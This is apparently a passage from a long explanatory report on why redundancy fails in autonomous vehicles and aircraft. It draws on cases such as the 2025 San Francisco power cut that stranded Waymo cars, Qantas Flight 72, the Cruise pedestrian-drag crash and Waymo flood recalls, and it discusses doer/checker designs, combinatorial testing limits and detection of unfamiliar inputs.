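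Philip Koopman, an expert on autonomous-vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, calls such events "cyber-hurricanes", because a hurricane damages a whole town at once. He wrote *Cyber-Hurricanes and Automotive Software* (2024) the day after a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world. Koopman warned that a botched update could put the same defect into every car of a make, including through a supplier's component they all share. His other examples include the loss of a central service, the corruption of a shared map, and a city-wide power cut that leaves a whole fleet of self-driving cars unable to handle dark traffic lights.

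A company can limit the damage from a bad update by sending it to a few cars first and keeping the old version ready. This works for a defect that shows up within days, but does little against one that appears only during some rare event, since by then every car has the new version. Shared software also has an advantage, because the company can send a fix to every car as quickly as it can spread a defect.

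### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and darkened many of its traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and wait for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and that the outage caused a spike in these requests and a backlog in answering them.

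In a fuller account to California's utilities commission, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. They had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At around 3 p.m. Waymo began to recall cars because the power cut had hit its own facilities too. At about 5 p.m. the requests rose far above normal and answers slowed, leaving some cars stationary at junctions. Waymo suspended its service at about 5.55 p.m.

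Waymo counted 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, the commission's threshold for a "stoppage event", and reported that in over 96% of them the car drove on by itself. In the rest, staff or emergency workers had to move the car. The count includes cars held up in ordinary traffic as well as those stopped at dark signals.

SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, described a worse evening, in which Waymo's cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. It also said more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but that appears to be the number of stops, and some cars stopped more than once. The Voice of San Francisco reported from a public hearing in March 2026 that the city's emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and that one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. Waymo apologised for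 the poor communication but declined to say how long its disabled cars had obstructed traffic.

Accounts of the cause differ slightly. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall about their vehicles' actions* reports that the cars lost contact with their base when the mobile network failed. Waymo's filing does not mention this and gives the volume of requests as the cause. Either way, the cars lost their human backup because they all needed it at once.

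Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time when its fleet numbered more than 2,500 cars. That can be enough if cars need help at unrelated times. Suppose each request takes a minute, so 70 assistants can answer 70 a minute. At 60 requests a minute, cars seldom wait long. At 80, the queue grows by ten every minute, and after an hour a car that joins it waits more than eight minutes. A one-third rise in demand makes a good service too slow to be useful, and this kind of sudden drop in performance defines brittleness.

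According to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some of the stalled robotaxis were also blocking others, so staff might have to free them in a particular order, which is hard for a company that treats each car as independent.

Koopman blamed the way Waymo managed its operations, not a software failure in the cars, according to Fortune (2025). Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the American road-safety regulator, called for rules requiring backup remote operations for catastrophic failures (Cyprus Mail, *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises*, 2026). Extra staff would help with a spike in demand, but not if the mobile network is down.

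Since the outage, Waymo has added an alarm for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic signals. The company can also mark a region as blacked out so that its cars send fewer confirmation requests. This removes the cause of the overload, but it adds another input shared by every car in the region, and an error in that input would affect them all.

Waymo's cars contributed to gridlock again on 4 July 2026, when more than 100,000 people came to see San Francisco's fireworks. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown fed holiday traffic* (2026) quotes a letter in which the mayor cited reports that the manual overrides for public-safety staff "did not work as designed". If those reports are right, a backup for the remote assistants also failed.

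### Four designs for a highway car

Engineers can reduce some dependencies inside a single car by choosing how its channels supervise each other. Drago and colleagues, from the University of Florence and the supplier TTTech Auto, compared four designs for a Level 4 car on highways. Three are doer/checker designs, in which one component drives and another monitors it and can override it.

- **Triple redundancy.** Three differently programmed channels each do the whole driving task, and two identical voters pass on a plan that at least two channels roughly agree on.
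- **Channel-wise doer/checker/fallback.** One monitor checks both the main system and a fallback system that can bring the car to a stop. If either driving system fails, the other stops the car.
- **Layer-wise doer/checker/fallback.** The main system and the fallback each have their own checker, and the car keeps driving if only the fallback fails.
- **AD-EYE.** A monitor sets limits on what the main system may do and hands over to a fallback if it exceeds them. Nothing checks the fallback's plans.

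If a design runs out of options, the car carries out an emergency stop that it has stored in advance.

The researchers built a probability model in which each car starts in working order and ends in either a safe stop or an unsafe state. They assumed that complex parts, such as a driving channel or a monitor, fail once in 100,000 hours and that simple parts, such as a voter, fail once in a million hours. In the main comparison, 12.5% of failures in complex parts come from shared causes, 30% produce wrong commands instead of no command, and the stored emergency stop works 85% of the time. For triple redundancy, they also varied how often healthy channels disagree, because different programs can produce different but equally good paths.

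The table ranks the designs over periods of up to 35,000 hours. Safety is the chance that the car has not reached an unsafe state, and reliability is the chance that it is still in service.

| Design | Safety rank | Reliability rank |
|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise doer/checker/fallback | 1 | 3 |
| Channel-wise doer/checker/fallback | 3, later 2 | 5 |
| Triple redundancy, rare disagreement | 2, later 3 | 1–2 |
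| AD-EYE | 4 | 4 |
| Triple redundancy, medium disagreement | 5 | 1–2 |
| Triple redundancy, frequent disagreement | 6 | 6 |

Diversity among the channels reduces shared mistakes, but here it also creates disagreements that the voters cannot resolve. Triple redundancy comes last on both measures when its healthy channels disagree once in 10,000 hours, more than three times as often as any of the three breaks. If every disagreement leaves the voters without a majority, about 39% of cars would make an emergency stop for this reason alone within 5,000 hours, and 15% of those stops would fail.

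The ranking also depends on how long the cars run. The model allows no repairs, so every car eventually stops. Once all have stopped, AD-EYE has the highest share of safe endings, followed by the channel-wise design. The layer-wise design drops to about the level of triple redundancy with rare disagreement, because both keep driving with broken parts, which leaves more time for a second failure. The early results probably matter more for real cars, which get repaired.

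Drago and colleagues found that the share of failures with a common cause hardly affected the proportion of safe and unsafe endings, and that a larger share lengthened the average time in service. The long periods without repair explain much of the apparent conflict with the earlier arithmetic. If two channels each fail on average once in 100,000 hours, and both work at the start of a ten-hour drive, a 12.5% share of common causes makes joint failure about 1,250 times more likely than if failures were independent. After 35,000 hours without repair, the same share raises the chance that both have failed only from 8.7% to 10.9%, because many channels have failed separately by then. The study is therefore poor evidence that common causes matter little on a single journey.

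Some of the model's inputs are estimates that an industry working group agreed on, and nobody has checked its results against real cars. The model leaves out the delay before a system detects a fault. It also assumes constant failure rates, so it cannot represent fog or a power cut making several parts fail more often at once. It models each car alone, without a shared map or remote-assistance centre.

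It also assumes that simple parts never share a fault and always fail silently. The two voters are identical, like the two units on Ariane 5. The stated reason for the assumption is that engineers can fully verify such simple parts. But verification checks a part against its specification, and the Ariane units followed theirs when they shut down.

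## How does algorithmic complexity limit redundancy?

Engineers can fully verify a component only if it is simple, and most software in an autonomous system is complex. Software is complex if its output depends on many interacting conditions, on what it has stored from earlier inputs, or on millions of numbers learned from data. Length matters less. A program that stores the names of 50,000 streets, for example, is long but simple because it treats every name the same way. Redundant copies of a complex program share its complexity, and the voter that chooses between their outputs can be complex too.

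In *Autonomous Systems*, Sifakis (2018) compares several machines on this scale. A thermostat switches a heater on at one temperature and off at another. A chess robot faces far more situations, but the rules of chess never change. A driverless car meets vehicles and obstacles whose number changes unpredictably, under traffic rules that are hard to write down formally.

### Counting the combinations

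Thirty yes-or-no conditions, such as whether it is dark, whether the road is wet and whether a cyclist is ahead, can combine in 2³⁰ (1,073,741,824) ways. Testing one combination a second would take 34 years, and each further condition doubles the time.

Haug, Marks and Dembski (2022), in *Exponential Contingency Explosion*, build a general argument on this arithmetic. They start with a washing machine that senses whether the load is light or heavy and whether the water is fairly clean or dirty, which gives four combinations, or "contingencies". With *A* sensors that each give one of *s* readings, and *E* features of the environment that each take one of *t* values, the number of contingencies is

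*s*ᴬ × *t*ᴱ.

Five sensors and five features with five values each already give nearly ten million contingencies. Haug and colleagues assume in their count that every component works perfectly, so adding spare parts does not address these contingencies.

The number of cases grows this fast only if the software uses all its sensor readings together. If its response to each sensor does not depend on the others, engineers can check the sensors one at a time, and 30 yes-or-no sensors give 60 cases instead of a billion. This modular design helps less with the environment, because each module may behave differently in each setting. Ten yes-or-no features of the environment give 1,024 settings, which raises the 60 cases to 61,440.

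Haug and colleagues list redundancy among the designs that keep parts separate. That description fits a swarm of drones that each work alone, but not a car that fuses data from its camera, lidar and radar. In such a car, an additional sensor adds combinations of readings, such as two sensors matching while a third differs.

The count exaggerates the difficulty, because software treats many combinations alike. If one of the 30 conditions is "something solid is within 20 metres", a rule to brake whenever it holds covers more than half a billion combinations. Combinatorial testing reduces the number of cases in a similar way. If a fault depends on only three of the conditions, testers need to cover only the 32,480 possible settings of three conditions. Haug and colleagues accept that expertise and well-chosen tests make design manageable.

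Their own examples also point to a different problem. They attribute the Uber crash in Tempe to designers who overlooked jaywalking, a single missing condition rather than one untested combination among billions. Exponential growth means nobody can test every combination, but it doesn't show how often the untested ones cause failures.

The count covers only a single moment, so in one respect it is too low. Software with a memory responds to sequences of readings, and 30 conditions at two successive moments can combine in more than a billion billion ways.

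### Qantas Flight 72

On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth when one of its three air data units began to send false readings. Two minutes later, the flight computers pushed the nose down so sharply that almost everyone without a seat belt hit the ceiling. At least 119 of the 315 people on board were injured, 12 of them seriously, according to *In-flight upset* (2011), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report.

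The other two units worked normally throughout the flight. For most data, the computers used the middle of the three readings, so one faulty unit could not distort the result. Airbus had made an exception for angle of attack. One sensor sits on the left of the nose and the other two sit close together on the right, so when the aircraft flies slightly sideways, both right-hand sensors can be wrong by a similar amount. A vote would then reject the left-hand sensor even if it was the most accurate.

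Airbus therefore used a more elaborate method:

1. Normally, the computer averages sensors 1 and 2, and limits how fast the result can change.
2. If either sensor strays too far from the middle of the three readings, the computer keeps using the last good value for 1.2 seconds.
3. If the stray reading lasts for more than one second, the computer rejects that unit for the rest of the flight.
4. When the 1.2 seconds are over, the computer accepts the current average once, without comparing the sensors or limiting the change, and returns to step 1.

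Two false spikes from the same unit could defeat this method if they came 1.2 seconds apart. The table follows Airbus's simulation of the first dive.

| Time from first spike | Sensor 1 | Sensor 2 | Angle the computer used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | False spike, shorter than one second | 2.3° | 2.3°, from memory |
| 1.2 seconds | Second spike, 50.6° | 2.3° | 26° |
| About 1.6 seconds | Spike ends | 2.3° | Falls gradually from 26° |

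The first spike was too short for the computer to reject the unit, and the second was present at the one moment when the computer made no comparison. An angle of 26° would mean that the aircraft was about to stall, so the computer lowered the nose. For about 1.8 seconds, the pilots' controls had no effect on the aircraft's pitch.

The A330 had three primary flight computers, each with two channels that checked each other. Different teams had programmed the channels, but from the same specification. After the first dive, the channels in the first computer disagreed because they had sampled the spikes at slightly different times, and that computer stopped controlling the elevators. Less than three minutes after the first dive, a new series of spikes caused the second computer to command another dive.

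The ATSB traces the flaw to a test flight in December 1991. Airbus had first used the A320's simpler method, but on that flight both right-hand sensors were briefly wrong and the computers rejected the correct one on the left. In response, Airbus added the 1.2-second hold. It also required a fresh reading after each hold, because an old value becomes dangerous during quick manoeuvres, but this requirement left the system briefly unprotected.

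The safety assessment of the flight controls ran to more than 2,000 pages. Airbus's engineers considered spikes from a single unit and concluded that no failure of one unit could cause such a dive. The only cause they found was two units failing together. The supplier's analysis of the units did not include repeated spikes, and Airbus told the investigators that nobody could simulate every combination of inputs.

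This was the only known case in more than 28 million flight hours. That rate is within the certification limit of one in ten million hours for a hazard of this severity. It is about 36 times Airbus's own target of one in a billion, though a single event gives only a rough estimate. The complex voter may well have prevented more trouble than it caused. But Airbus made it complex to handle two sensors that could fail together, and that complexity let faulty data from a single unit through.

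### Systems tuned to expected disturbances

The A320 and A380 process angle of attack without a hold, and the ATSB judges that the spikes would not have affected them significantly. Airbus had protected the A330 against a disturbance it had seen, but the protection exposed the aircraft to a new one. In 1999 the physicist Jean Carlson and the engineer John Doyle proposed a general account of this pattern, called highly optimised tolerance, in which a system tuned to withstand expected disturbances becomes more sensitive to unexpected ones and to small design flaws.

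Carlson and Doyle illustrated it with a model of forest fires:

1. Each cell of a square grid either holds a tree or is empty.
2. One spark lands on a random cell, and some parts of the grid attract more sparks than others.
3. If the cell holds a tree, the fire spreads from neighbour to neighbour until it has burned every tree connected to the first. If the cell is empty, nothing burns.
4. The score of a layout is the average share of the grid that still holds trees afterwards.
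5. The designer adds trees one at a time, always in the cell that gives the highest score.

If trees grow at random, the score is highest when they fill about 59% of a large grid. Beyond that density, most of the trees belong to one connected group, and a single spark can destroy it. The designer's forest holds many more trees because thin lines of empty cells divide it into blocks, which are smaller where sparks are more common.

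If firebreaks can divide a 100-hectare forest into 12 blocks, and 90% of fires start in the western half, the best plan puts nine blocks in the west and three in the east.

| Layout | Average loss if 90% of fires start in the west | Average loss if 90% start in the east |
|---|---|---|
| Nine blocks west, three east | 6.7 hectares | 15.6 hectares |
| Six blocks in each half | 8.3 hectares | 8.3 hectares |

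The tuned forest loses 20% less than the even one if the fires follow the expected pattern, but 87% more if the pattern reverses.

Part of this applies to autonomous systems. Developers usually train a neural network to minimise its average error, so conditions that make up 1% of the training data have little influence on the result, much like the eastern half of the forest. If developers tune every redundant channel to the same expected conditions, the channels will be weak in the same places. Testing that focuses on common situations has a similar effect.

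Other features of the model do not carry over. In the forest, a firebreak in one place means one fewer elsewhere, but engineers can sometimes remove a weakness without creating another. According to the ATSB, Airbus redesigned its method after the accident so that false data from any one unit could not affect it. Designers can also plan for the worst case instead of the average, as the even layout does. Carlson and Doyle's model also produces many small fires and a few enormous ones, but that result depends on how fire travels through connected trees, which has no clear counterpart in a car's perception software. The model explains how tuning can cause brittleness, but engineers still have to find out whether it has done so in a particular machine.

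### Why learned channels are harder to judge

The Qantas 72 investigators could compare the software with its specification and show that the specification was at fault. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) report in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* that this is the usual pattern in aviation. They say no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure to check software against its specification. The mistakes came earlier, when engineers identified hazards and decided what the software had to do.

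Engineers cannot write a complete specification for a neural network that detects pedestrians, because nobody can define in terms of pixels what a pedestrian looks like. They can test the network on images that people have labelled, but the images it receives on the road have no labels. If two conventional computers give different answers to a calculation, an engineer can later work out the right answer and find the faulty computer, but if two networks classify a shape in the fog differently, there is no complete specification to show which has malfunctioned, and both may be working as their developers intended.

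Code coverage, a standard measure of how thoroughly software has been tested, is also much less useful for neural networks. For conventional software, engineers record which lines and branches their tests have run, because untested code may hide a fault. A neural network, however, runs almost the same multiplications and additions for every image, so a single picture of an empty road can exercise nearly all of its code. How the network responds to a cyclist depends on its learned numbers, and code coverage doesn't measure whether those numbers are right.

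Tracking which artificial neurons the tests have activated is a finer measure, but the number of combinations is again a problem. Thirty neurons that are each active or inactive have over a billion possible patterns, and real networks have far more than thirty neurons. Even when an input produces a pattern that the tests have covered, the network may give a wrong answer.

### A simple checker for a complex doer

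A system can still be verifiable when one of its channels is complex. In a doer/checker architecture, the checker can be much simpler than the doer, because it only has to detect when the doer is about to break a safety rule and then respond safely.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, give the example of a drone that must stay inside a block of airspace. Neural networks may fly the drone, but a conventional navigation system can determine whether it is near the boundary, and a conventional guidance system can turn it back. The checker needs only a position and a map of the boundary, so the number of objects on the ground does not affect it. Designers can also change the task to make such a checker possible, for example by giving a driverless bus its own fenced track.

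In 2012, Bev Littlewood and John Rushby showed how much a checker of this kind can contribute. Let *p*_A be the probability that the doer fails on a randomly chosen demand. For the checker, they used the probability that it is imperfect, *p*_B, meaning that it contains any fault that could ever make it fail. The reasoning has three steps:

- The system fails only if the doer and the checker fail on the same demand, and a perfect checker never fails, so the checker must be imperfect.
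- To be cautious, assume that an imperfect checker fails every time the doer does.
- Whether the checker contains a fault was settled when engineers finished building it, so it does not depend on which demand comes next. If *p*_A is known, learning that the checker has a fault does not change the chance that the doer fails on that demand.

The two probabilities can therefore be multiplied:

P(both fail) ≤ *p*_A × *p*_B.

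Multiplying the failure probabilities of two fallible programs does not give the probability that both fail, because, as Eckhardt and Lee showed, hard inputs make them fail together. Hard inputs can't cause such a joint failure when one of the programs is a faultless checker, since it doesn't fail on any input.

Suppose the doer fails once in 1,000 demands and an assessor is 95% confident that the checker has no faults, so *p*_B is 0.05. The bound is then five failures in 100,000 demands. This is an average over the assessor's uncertainty about the checker, with a 95% chance that the pair never fails and a 5% chance that it fails as often as the doer alone. Tests can establish the doer's rate with about 3,000 failure-free trials, while the checker's figure comes from analysis of its design.

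The result holds under several conditions. One is that *p*_A and *p*_B are known, when in practice an assessor has doubts about both, and the doubts may be connected. If the engineers have misunderstood the hazard, for instance, both the doer and the checker may be wrong. Littlewood and Rushby handle this by setting aside a probability *C* for a shared mistake and assuming that both components then always fail, which gives a bound of

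*C* + (1 − *C*) × *p*_A × *p*_B.

With *C* at one in 10,000, the bound in the example triples to 15 in 100,000.

"Perfect" also means perfect for the task as a whole, including the requirements, so a checker that flawlessly implements the wrong rule counts as imperfect. The proof covers only design faults. Engineers have to account separately for broken hardware and false sensor data.

The simple product covers only cases in which the checker should act but does not. Unnecessary interventions need their own limit, because a reliable doer does not protect against them. Littlewood and Rushby analysed these interventions separately for this reason. On Qantas 72, for example, the stall protection overrode pilots who were flying normally.

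### Checkers that share the doer's perception

A checker that might be perfect is much harder to build for a driverless car on a public road. A conventional program can check the car's planned path, since the physics of speed and braking distance is well understood. But Bloomfield and Rushby point out that such a checker often relies on the doer's perception, so if the doer misses a pedestrian, the checker does too. Even if the checker's calculations are faultless, *p*_B for avoiding pedestrians is close to 1, so the bound is little better than the doer's own failure rate.

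Several published proposals guard against bad plans but not against missed objects. One is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules for keeping safe distances.

Giving the checker its own simple perception removes the dependence but narrows what it can check. Emergency braking triggered by conventional radar software can respond to a large object straight ahead. But American data on human drivers' crashes include 37 types of crash, and tests by the American Automobile Association found that existing emergency brakes did nothing to prevent side-on collisions at junctions. For those crashes the car would have no verified checker. A simple checker also brakes for harmless things. The doer may correctly decide to drive over a cardboard box, but the checker brakes hard. To avoid this, the doer's designers have to allow for the checker's behaviour, which makes the two dependent again.

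A second neural network, trained separately and perhaps using different sensors, could check for more kinds of danger. Bloomfield and Rushby consider the evidence for such a checker weak, because engineers can neither verify it nor show that it fails independently of the doer. They would still include it as a middle layer between the doer and a simple emergency brake. If the doer makes a dangerous plan once in 1,000 hours and the middle layer stops nine out of ten, the emergency brake has to act on such plans only once in 10,000 hours, which makes its roughness easier to accept. If the middle layer is worse than expected, passengers will have more abrupt stops, but the safety argument still rests on the brake.

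Bloomfield and Rushby also suggest several simple checkers, each for a narrow set of conditions, such as radar braking for dense traffic and longer-range cameras with conventional software for motorways. Each would be easier to verify than one checker for every road. A further component would have to recognise the conditions and select the right checker, and a mistake could leave the car with the wrong one. They think this component might be simple enough to verify, but they present it as a possibility, not a tested design.

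## What happens when a system meets conditions nobody anticipated?

A checker built for fog or dense traffic covers only conditions that somebody has listed. A situation missing from the list is usually missing for every channel, because the channels share the same requirements and much of their training data. Suppose a car's three computers all assume that other vehicles travel in the direction they are pointing. If one doesn't, all three computers make the same wrong prediction about its movement, and the voter detects no disagreement.

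The same thing can happen across a fleet that runs one version of the software. On 18 May 2026, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes under construction. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo explains that the software gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. Seven cars are very unlikely to have made this kind of mistake on the same day for unrelated reasons.

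### Why surprises keep coming

Marron, Limonad and colleagues (2020), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, give five reasons why engineers can never list every event in advance:

- People will invent new objects and machines after the system goes into service.
- Developers leave out some unlikely events to save time and money.
- A successful product ends up in places its developers did not know.
- Events and conditions combine in more ways than any testing tool can analyse.
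- Attackers look for exactly the cases that developers overlooked.

The first and third reasons matter less for a robotaxi company, which chooses its cities and can update its own cars within weeks, but the fourth applies fully.

Rare events can matter a great deal if there are enough kinds of them. Suppose there are 10,000 kinds of surprise, and a car meets each kind once in 100 million miles on average. After ten million miles, a test fleet has only about a 10% chance of having met any particular kind. But a car will meet a surprise of some kind every 10,000 miles on average. *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* compares severe crashes to lottery jackpots in reverse, because they matter most but are too rare to appear in the training data.

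Developers often improve a car by driving it until something goes wrong and then fixing the cause. Suppose they fix each kind of surprise perfectly the first time any of their cars meets it. After the fleet has driven *M* miles, the share of kinds of surprise it has not yet met is e^(−*M*/100 million).

| Miles driven by the fleet | Kinds not yet met | Average distance between new surprises |
|---|---|---|
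| 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 miles |
| 10 million | 9,048 | 11,000 miles |
| 100 million | 3,679 | 27,000 miles |
| 500 million | 67 | 1.5 million miles |

If a self-driving car faces ten kinds of surprise, each occurring about once every 100,000 miles, it will meet one surprise about every 10,000 miles, and a million miles of driving would almost certainly reveal all ten kinds. Another car could meet surprises just as often from thousands of rarer kinds, most of which would remain undiscovered after the same distance. Two cars can therefore have the same failure rate today but very different prospects of improvement.

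The prospects are worse if there are even rarer kinds of surprise. If there are also 100,000 kinds that each occur once in a billion miles, and a million kinds that each occur once in ten billion, each group adds another surprise every 10,000 miles, so the car now meets one about every 3,300 miles. After 500 million miles, even if each kind is fixed perfectly once the car has met it, the car still meets a surprise about every 6,400 miles. The numbers in this example are invented. Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed. Koopman argued in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) that a heavy tail could make it impossible to reach acceptable safety just by driving and fixing each failure.

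It is optimistic to assume that every fix works perfectly. Late in 2025, Waymo updated its software to stop its cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that most of the violations under investigation happened after the company said it had deployed the fix.

Most surprises do little harm. There is about one death per 92 million miles on American roads. A car that met a surprise every 10,000 miles would match that rate if about one surprise in 9,000 caused a death and nothing else did. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) claims less than a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers over more than 100 million driverless miles. If that is right, the cars handle most surprises safely, or at least fail at low speed without hurting anyone.

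### The towed pickup

On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup that faced backwards and sat at an angle, straddling a traffic lane and a turn lane. A driverless Waymo car hit the pickup. The tow truck kept going, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Neither car had passengers, nobody was hurt, and the damage was minor.

Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) traces both collisions to a wrong prediction of how the pickup would move, which occurred because the pickup and the tow truck faced different directions. The failed assumption was apparently that a vehicle moves in the direction it faces. The recall covered about 444 cars, according to Fronteras Desk's *Waymo issues recall after 2 vehicles collide with same tow truck* (2024).

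Another sensor would probably not have helped, because Waymo blames the prediction, not a failure to detect the pickup. A second computer with the same software wouldn't have helped either, since the second car in effect tested that and made the same mistake. A predictor built on a different principle might have been right. For example, a program that projects each object's recent movement forward would have predicted that the pickup would follow the tow truck, though it would do worse with a pedestrian about to step off the kerb.

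The fleet also had a few minutes to learn from the first collision. Marron and colleagues propose that autonomous vehicles share their observations of unfamiliar objects, and a warning about this pickup could have reached the second car in time. Waymo began installing its software fix nine days later and finished in January.

### The Cruise crash

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a pedestrian in San Francisco was crossing against the signal ahead of two cars, a Nissan with a human driver and a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. She crossed the Cruise car's lane, then stopped in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her and threw her into the path of the Cruise car, which ran over her and stopped. The Cruise car then started moving again to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

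Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, reconstructed the sequence from an investigation that Cruise had commissioned, including a technical analysis by the consultants Exponent:

| Time from the Cruise car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −4.8 seconds | The car's predicted paths for the Nissan and the pedestrian suggest that they may collide |
| −2.9 seconds | The Nissan hits the pedestrian |
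| −0.78 seconds | She enters the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead of it |
| −0.25 seconds | The car's software commands braking and steering |
| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 seconds | The car comes to a stop |
| 1.83 seconds | It moves off to pull over |
| 8.8 seconds | It stops for good |

At least two assumptions failed. Before the impact, the software predicted paths for two other road users but did not account for the possibility that they might hit each other. Braking as soon as the pedestrian entered the lane would have avoided her. After the impact, the software classified the crash as a side-on collision, for which its programmed response was to clear the road. This manoeuvre was pointless because the car was already in the lane next to the kerb, but the software had the car's location wrong, according to CarSifu's *How GM's Cruise robotaxi tech failures led it to drag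 pedestrian 6 metres*.

The car's own body blocked much of the lidar's view of the pedestrian at close range, so a sensor facing under the car might have helped a little. But a side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout, and the software briefly detected them without recognising or tracking them. Exponent found no fault in the hardware or software, which makes the crash a case of functional insufficiency.

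A much cruder check limited the harm. The pedestrian's body held the car back, which made one wheel spin, and the software responded to the wheel slip by slowing the car to a stop. Otherwise the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet. The check worked even though perception had failed, because it did not depend on recognising a person.

Cruise staff later called the idea of tracking a pedestrian through such a collision "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical". The exact sequence was unusual, but Koopman points out several warning signs that could be recognized without foreseeing it, such as a pedestrian stranded in a traffic lane with a car approaching. Exponent accepted that at least some human drivers would have braked or swerved.

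### Floodwater

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of road with a speed limit of 40 mph. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. The water swept it into a creek. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles.

The car's design relied on the false assumption that slowing down is a sufficient response to water of unknown depth. The car didn't need another camera to detect the water, and a second computer with the same rule would also have driven on. Measuring the depth would have helped, but a camera or lidar mostly registers the surface of muddy water. The car could perhaps have estimated the depth by comparing the waterline with the mapped height of the road, which would be a new function rather than a backup for an old one. A simpler rule, to stop short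 of water that might be too deep, would also have saved the car.

On the day of the accident, Waymo restricted where and when its cars could drive, but a month later another empty car got stuck on a flooded street in Atlanta. Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk* reports that the company then stopped service in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Houston, as it had already done in San Antonio. NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026) shows that Waymo had so far only tightened its weather limits and changed its maps, and was still developing a permanent remedy, although The Next Web described the Atlanta incident as the failure of a software patch.

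### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Engineers can't anticipate every condition an autonomous car will meet, but they can try to make it recognise unfamiliar ones. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020) describes three ways to detect an out-of-distribution input to a neural network. Software can compare the input with the training data, check how confident the network is in each possible answer, or examine quantities inside the network, such as gradients, which measure how a small change in the network's numbers would affect its output.

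A detector of this kind needs a very low rate of false alarms. The car in the earlier example meets one real surprise every 10,000 miles, or every 400 hours at an average of 25 mph. If the detector checks the scene once a second and raises a false alarm in 1% of checks, it produces 14,400 false alarms for each real surprise. At a rate of one in 10,000, it still produces 144, or one every 2.8 hours. If cars stopped for every alarm, a fleet of 3,000 on the road would make more than 1,000 needless stops an hour.

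Many surprises are also familiar things in an unfamiliar arrangement. A detector that looks for strange images might have found nothing unusual in the Phoenix scene, with its pickup and tow truck, or in the Cruise scene, with its pedestrian and Nissan. In San Antonio the car detected the danger but responded to it wrongly.

Lohn objects that detecting unfamiliar inputs is directly useful only if the system has a safe mode to fall back on. A driver-assistance system can hand over to an alert driver, but a car with no steering wheel and a sleeping passenger has to choose between swerving and staying on course, however strange the input is. He says the same problem arises for military systems that have lost communications and cyber-defence systems that act too fast for a person to intervene. He concludes that developers also need to know how well a system performs on unfamiliar inputs. In his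 experiment, some image classifiers deteriorated only gradually.

A car can still give less weight to a camera whose readings are doubtful, but it then depends on fewer sensors. The benefit is therefore limited by how often this happens and how independent the others are.

The objection is strongest when there is little time, but the Cruise car had more than four seconds' warning and could safely have slowed down for most of that time. The San Antonio car could have stopped before it reached the water. Early detection would have helped in both cases if the software had linked it to a suitable response.

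Waymo's experience later in 2026 supports part of Lohn's argument. The company resumed service in San Antonio in September after software updates that included floodwater detection, according to KSAT's *Waymo launches fully autonomous ride-hailing service in San Antonio* (2026). On 18 November, heavy rain flooded streets in San Francisco. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck on flooded streets* (2026) describes one car stopped in a flooded crosswalk and another idling in the middle of a road with its rider told to stay inside. It is unclear whether the cars were unable to move or their software kept them stopped. If the software kept them stopped, it had detected the flood but had no good way to deal with it.

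### Narrowing the operational design domain

A company can also keep its cars away from conditions they handle badly. This is one of the few responses that works against problems nobody has anticipated, because a fleet that stays off freeways avoids every problem that occurs there. Waymo stopped driving on freeways across the United States in November 2026, after California barred its cars from the state's freeways because of incidents that included driving into construction zones. The company had already recalled the software and updated the whole fleet in June to improve how the cars handle such zones.

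The restriction has to take effect before the danger arrives. Carscoops reports that Waymo relies on National Weather Service alerts to prepare for bad weather, but rain in Atlanta fell so fast that the car was stuck before any alert went out. In San Francisco on 18 November, Waymo paused its service only after cars had stopped in the floods. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026) reports that at 4 a.m. on 23 November the company suspended service ahead of forecast storms.

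The Cruise crash happened on an ordinary city street with a 25 mph limit. No practical restriction on where or when robotaxis drive would have ruled out those conditions, because a company that can stay in business while avoiding floods and freeways still has to drive among pedestrians and other drivers.

### Stopping safely

When a driverless car cannot continue, its last resort is to reach what the industry calls a minimal risk condition, usually by stopping or pulling over. Koopman notes that the term only means a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash, though not necessarily to the lowest possible level.

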